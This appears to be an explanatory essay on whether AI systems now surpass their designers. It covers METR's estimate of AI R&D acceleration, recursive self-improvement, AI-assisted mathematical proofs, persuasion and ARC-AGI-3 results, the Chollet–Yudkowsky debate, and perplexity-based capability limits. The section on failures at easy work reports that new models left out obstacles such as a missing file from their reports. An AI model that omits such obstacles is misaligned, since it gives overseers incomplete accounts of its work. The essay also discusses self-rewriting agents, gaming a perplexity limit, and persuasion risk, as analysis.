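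METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

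The public evidence for this is mainly an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

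METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

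Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to speed up. METR disclosed how much was missing, but readers still have to rely partly on its judgement of data they can't see. Anthropic's earlier public account was also less informative than its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a confidential version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

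These measurements describe companies in which people and AI work together, so none of them shows that AI systems are better researchers than people. A tool can double someone's output without being able to do the job alone. A direct test would compare what the AI systems achieve on their own with what the staff achieve without AI, and no laboratory has published one.

### From one improvement to a continuing series

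The measurements matter partly because progress could keep accelerating if AI helps to build a better AI, which then helps even more. But one improvement doesn't mean that others will follow at the same rate.

Suppose that the first generation of AI researchers adds an amount *g* to the pace of research, and that each later generation adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed

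*g*/(1 − *r*)

With *g* = 50% and *r* = 0.5, the generations add 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, and the pace never quite doubles. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains add up without limit. One measurement of the pace gives some idea of *g*, but estimating *r* requires measuring several generations in a row.

Kapoor and Narayanan stress a different limit, called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

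overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half the work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.98 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The slow half might be choosing what to study, or waiting for large training runs and real-world experiments to finish.

How much more AI can speed up the work therefore depends on what lies behind a doubling like the one METR estimated. If AI has made half the work almost instantaneous, speeding up that half further will hardly help, but if it has made all the work twice as fast, there may be plenty of room for more. METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which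 AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz thinks that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, and adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

Smaller experiments give mixed evidence about repeated gains. In Yang's search, Claude Opus was still finding better pretraining methods in the last of ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 stopped finding better ones early on. Yang's team didn't test whether its discoveries worked in larger models, and they might not, since an idea from Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents produced no significant gain in a full-scale commercial model. Repeated gains would stall if improvements to small test systems never carried over to the models that do the research.

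Some AI systems already use their improvements to improve themselves further. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and selects them by their scores on programming tests. But the tests and parts of the search procedure never change. An agent could therefore keep getting better at rewriting itself as long as the tests reward it, without becoming able to judge whether they are the right tests.

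Alexander's theorem doesn't rule out a long series, because it doesn't apply to trained models. In practice, the limits may depend on the kind of work. Improvements in how cheaply or quickly a model runs can be clearly measured, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress there. They doubt these gains will lead to explosive progress overall, but they plan to repeat their tests regularly because better training could give agents some of the judgement they lacked.

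## Whether better results amount to greater intelligence

AI systems have also matched or outperformed leading specialists in several fields outside AI research. Whether this makes them more intelligent than people depends on what "intelligent" means and on how much of the work people did for them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. Up to one billion there are 50,847,534 primes. The formula gives about 50,849,235, which is only 1,701 too many. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that guarantees this kind of accuracy for ever. It implies that for all but small *x*, the error is always less than

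√*x* · ln *x* / 8π

which is about 26,000 when *x* is a billion. For more than 160 years, nobody could prove that the estimate never goes badly wrong further on.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

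Alpöge directed the early part of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right situation in which to try the combination on the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He expected one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, to astonish other mathematicians.

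An expert therefore chose the direction, and the model went further along it than he could. Other results needed less guidance. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Anthropic describes an earlier case in which someone asked Claude to tackle the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a different new result on the way and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

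One could object that AI systems solve whichever famous problems suit them, and that people then treat those problems as the important ones. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, replied that this doesn't explain the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of very capable AI. They also hadn't expected a proof so soon. A week earlier, the forecast on the website Metaculus was 2035, though Mowshowitz points out that some forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date.

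A different objection is that mathematics aims at understanding, which this proof has not yet provided. Torres notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician almost seven years to read at a hundred pages a day. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But Buzzard was describing what people understand, not what the model does. A better test of the model's understanding is whether it can use the same ideas elsewhere. There is some evidence that it can, since Alpöge reported that the method easily extended to a more general form of the hypothesis.

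### Exotic spheres

Two weeks later, an AI system settled a major question in topology, the study of the properties that shapes keep when they are stretched or bent without tearing. Two spaces have the same topology if there is a one-to-one correspondence between them that is continuous in both directions. They are the same in a stricter sense if the correspondence can also be smooth in both directions. The function *y* = *x*³ meets the first condition but not the second. It is smooth and pairs numbers one to one, but its inverse, the cube root, isn't smooth at zero because its graph is vertical there.

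The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as that sphere. To disprove it, mathematicians must build a space with the sphere's topology and show that every correspondence between the two fails to be smooth. (Finding one that fails is not enough. The cube function fails for the number line, but *y* = *x* is a smooth correspondence.) They do this with invariants, which are quantities that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly the same. If an invariant differs between two spaces, no correspondence between them is smooth.

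GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December, that disprove the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres. The Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. It doesn't cover further results in the papers, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

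OpenAI credits the papers to an unnamed internal model. That doesn't show how far its staff steered the work, but other people did supply some of the ideas. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognised that one of the model's two lines of proof follows a research programme Morrison had helped to develop with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. That line doesn't have a Lean proof yet, and the proof that has been checked uses a different invariant.

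The results on these two problems go beyond what everyone who had ever worked on them had achieved, including the people whose methods the models used. Counting all of these people as designers is the strictest reading of the term. The Riemann proof was the joint work of Alpöge and a machine, but nobody had found it without the machine.

### Forecasts, donations and unfamiliar games

AI systems have matched very good human forecasters but not surpassed them. Ben Wilson, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Developers build these programs and choose their models and instructions, but the forecasts are scored against what actually happened.

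The evidence for superiority is stronger in persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Researchers chose what the systems should argue for, and the systems supplied the arguments.

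Persuading someone isn't the same as being right, and an AI system may win partly because it has more facts at hand and never gets tired. Still, the system was competing against specialists at a task that depends on responding to another person.

The ARC-AGI-3 test is meant to measure something closer to general intelligence. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

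Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

The setup is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The gap of almost 30 points could mean that people contributed some of the ability when they adapted the setup, or that the standard version held the model back, as a badly designed screen would hold back a human player. Either way, the models improved greatly in less than a year on a test designed to be easy for people and hard for machines.

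### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than skill itself. If one learner passes the driving test after 20 lessons and another after 200, they may drive equally well, but the first has learned more efficiently. On this definition, Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov showed nothing about its intelligence, because its engineers supplied the skill.

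Leaving out some weights, Chollet's measure is the average over many tasks of

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

where the top line is larger when the task differs more from what the system has met before. A system scores highly if it masters unfamiliar tasks after starting with little knowledge and getting little practice.

People do far better than trained systems by this measure if one counts everything the systems learned from. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go against itself, about 290 times the 73,000 that a professional would play at five games a day for forty years. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words, and a language model trained on ten trillion words has had roughly 45,000 times as many.

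The comparison slightly understates the language model's efficiency, because the model also learns far more than one person does, including law, chemistry and dozens of languages. But even if it learned as much as a thousand people, it would still have needed about 45 times as many words as a person to learn the same amount.

Under Chollet's formula, counting pretraining as prior knowledge rather than experience doesn't make a model more intelligent, because both are in the denominator. A defender of the models might still argue for counting it this way, on the grounds that pretraining corresponds to evolution rather than to a person's lifetime. That argument suggests measuring how quickly a model learns something new after pretraining, just as one might measure how quickly an adult who speaks four languages learns a fifth. ARC-AGI-3 measures roughly this, and a full score means that the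 model needed about as few actions as the people it was compared with.

In practice, this later efficiency may matter more. A company can train a model once and then run millions of copies without repeating the training. People can't copy what they know this way, so each new doctor has to go through medical school.

Chollet's definition describes a real ability, and anyone who adopts it can reasonably deny that AlphaZero was more intelligent than a Go professional. But it gives no reason to think that machines can't also become more efficient learners than people. It also makes intelligence a poor predictor of who will win, since a fast learner who has just taken up chess will lose to a slow learner who has played for thirty years.

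### Brains and civilisations

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet made a broader case against the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself. He argued that a mind's ability depends on its situation. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence, and a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. If brains alone gave people great power, people with exceptionally high IQs would be solving problems that everyone else had thought unsolvable, but he saw little sign of this.

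He concluded that most of our problem-solving ability lies in books, tools, science and other people. In his view, civilisation might eventually build an AI more intelligent than any one person, but that AI, like a single person, could not build something more intelligent than itself. It would add its work to everyone else's, and progress would continue at about the same pace.

Chollet therefore accepted that a machine might surpass each of its designers, but denied that it could then surpass the civilisation that made it. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he had co-founded.

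Chollet had used the no free lunch theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence for particular problems. Yudkowsky answered that some methods are still more general than others in a world that contains patterns. One method might always give a coin a 73% chance of landing heads, which works only for one kind of coin. Another, Laplace's rule, learns from the results. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at

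(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

so after four heads and no tails it says 5/6. This works for a coin with any bias, but if heads and tails strictly alternate, the rule stays close to one half, while a person soon spots the pattern. The person's method is the more general of the two, even though no method is best for every possible sequence. In the same way, he argued, people are more general than octopuses, since people have walked on the Moon.

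He replied to the point about high IQs that human brains are nearly all alike, like cars of one model whose engines differ slightly in size. We can therefore learn little from the limits of human variation about what a different kind of mind could do. People have built rockets, for example, though even the cleverest chimpanzee never has.

He answered the argument about civilisation with the example of Go. People had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations, and no individual could have reinvented it. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days. So it isn't generally true that a single agent can go only slightly further than civilisation has gone, and Chollet would have to explain why it should be true of designing AI.

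This is a good reply to a general rule, but it doesn't show that designing AI is like Go, where exact rules make practice almost unlimited. Yudkowsky also cited a game that Kasparov won against thousands of people who chose their moves together online. This shows that a group's ability can be less than the sum of its members' abilities. But Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents, so the game is weak evidence about how well one mind could do without a civilisation to learn from.

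They also disagreed about what limits progress. Chollet held that human brains had never been an important bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast, but whose computers stayed the same, might make progress 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that figure means that only about 2% of the work can't be sped up. If waiting for experiments took 20% of the time, progress could never be more than five times as fast. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the work can't be sped up, which someone could measure.

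The Riemann proof gives each of them some support. Torres reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, so civilisation provided nearly all the ingredients, as Chollet would expect. But no person had combined them. A model that has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime can hold much of a civilisation's knowledge, which weakens Chollet's comparison between one AI and one person.

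### Work that people find easy

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on tasks with verifiable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. They also think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its abilities. On this view, the proofs show how good AI has become at one kind of work, but they aren't a basis for predicting how good it will be at, say, running a school.

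The training methods behind these systems need a reliable signal of success, so one would expect such a gap. The mathematical results fit this explanation well, as do the poor results of AI agents given open-ended questions about AI. The persuasion result fits less well because no proof checker exists for good arguments, although donations are easy to count.

AI systems also still fail at things that people find easy. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. A junior office worker would usually know to mention such an obstacle. Extra instructions greatly reduced these omissions, so the models seem to have been able to report the obstacles they often left out.

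That same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (*Fortune*, November 2026) also reports the company's own figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles.

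One can call Waymo's system a better driver than a person because it injures fewer people, or a worse one because it failed to stop for the police when nearly any person would have. People's abilities are uneven too, but in ways we are used to. Someone who drives safely for years will almost certainly understand a roadblock, whereas AI systems can combine great skill with failures that nobody thought to test for. KataGo, for example, is highly skilled at Go but lost to an amateur who used a simple trick.

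### What would count as more intelligent

One view is that being more intelligent than people means doing better than them on many tasks. If a new colleague proved famous conjectures, forecast as well as professionals and out-argued debating champions, nobody would question her intelligence. On this view, machines have already exceeded their designers in some important areas, and the main question is how many more areas will follow.

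The difficulty is deciding which tasks belong on the list. A calculator beats everyone at millions of different sums, but it would be silly to count each one as a separate victory. The list also has to give some weight to tasks that people do without noticing, such as understanding why a policeman has parked across the road.

A stricter view requires evidence that a general ability lies behind the results. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a few scores help predict the rest. The same tests may predict less about an AI system, because its developers may have trained it heavily on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The best evidence would come from tasks unlike anything in the system's training. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to provide such tasks, and the November scores are hard to dismiss, but it covers only small games.

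No one has yet shown that AI systems are more intelligent than people by this standard, though the case is much stronger than it was in March. The standard does not rule out the possibility.

There may also be no single scale of intelligence. Suppose a system scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in practical judgement, while a person scores 60 and 80. If both subjects count equally, the person is ahead by 70 to 67.5. If mathematics counts for 60%, the system is ahead by 73 to 68. Neither weighting is the correct one, so which is more intelligent depends on what the intelligence is for. A system would be ahead on every weighting only if it were better at everything.

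This view fits the uneven results of 2026 better than the other two do. It means asking separately about each ability whether machines can exceed their designers. They clearly can at proving theorems, probably can at persuasion, and cannot yet at forecasting or open-ended research.

The three views disagree more about what to call intelligence than about danger. An AI system that could talk people into handing over money or passwords would be dangerous even if it understood nothing about running a school. Yudkowsky made this point to Chollet, arguing that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that anyone who would rather not call that a gap in intelligence can "call it what you like".

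Generality still affects the size of the risk. A system that is excellent at a few things and poor at others may fail partway through a long plan, which gives people a chance to stop it. But they can rely on this only if they know where the system is weak, and those weaknesses may disappear in the next model.

### Measuring how far ahead AI is

If there is no single scale of intelligence, it is hard to write a rule that limits how far AI may exceed people. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of such limits. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. *The Next Web*, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), reports that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from Pachocki.

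Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *N* words that actually come next. Then

perplexity = exp[(1/*N*) Σ ln(1/*p*ᵢ)]

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/100, its perplexity is 100, as if it were guessing at random among a hundred words each time. If it gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4.

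Perplexity is an attractive measure because developers can calculate it for any model and any text, and because predicting text well requires many different abilities. But it is an odd way to compare machines with people. Shlegeris and colleagues showed in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were already worse at this task than even fairly small models, which were far less capable than people at nearly everything else. A model's lead over humans in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that it leads in anything that matters. At best, perplexity can show how far one model has surpassed another.

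Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on this measure on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

To game the measure, a developer might take a model that gives three possible next words probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and adjust its output to 50%, 25% and 25%. When the first word is correct, the measured error rises from 0.22 to 0.69, so the model looks much weaker. But the first word is still the most probable, so a user who always takes the most probable word would notice no difference.

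Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is more serious, because a company could obey the limit honestly and still defeat its purpose. Pretraining reduces perplexity, but reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without reducing it. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrain pretraining but not reinforcement learning, which could still make models better at mathematics, persuasion and hacking.

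Regulators could instead set a separate limit for each dangerous ability, such as persuading people or breaking into computers. This would avoid the need for a single scale, but it would require many tests that stay informative as models improve. A test can stop being informative quickly, as when scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% in eight months.
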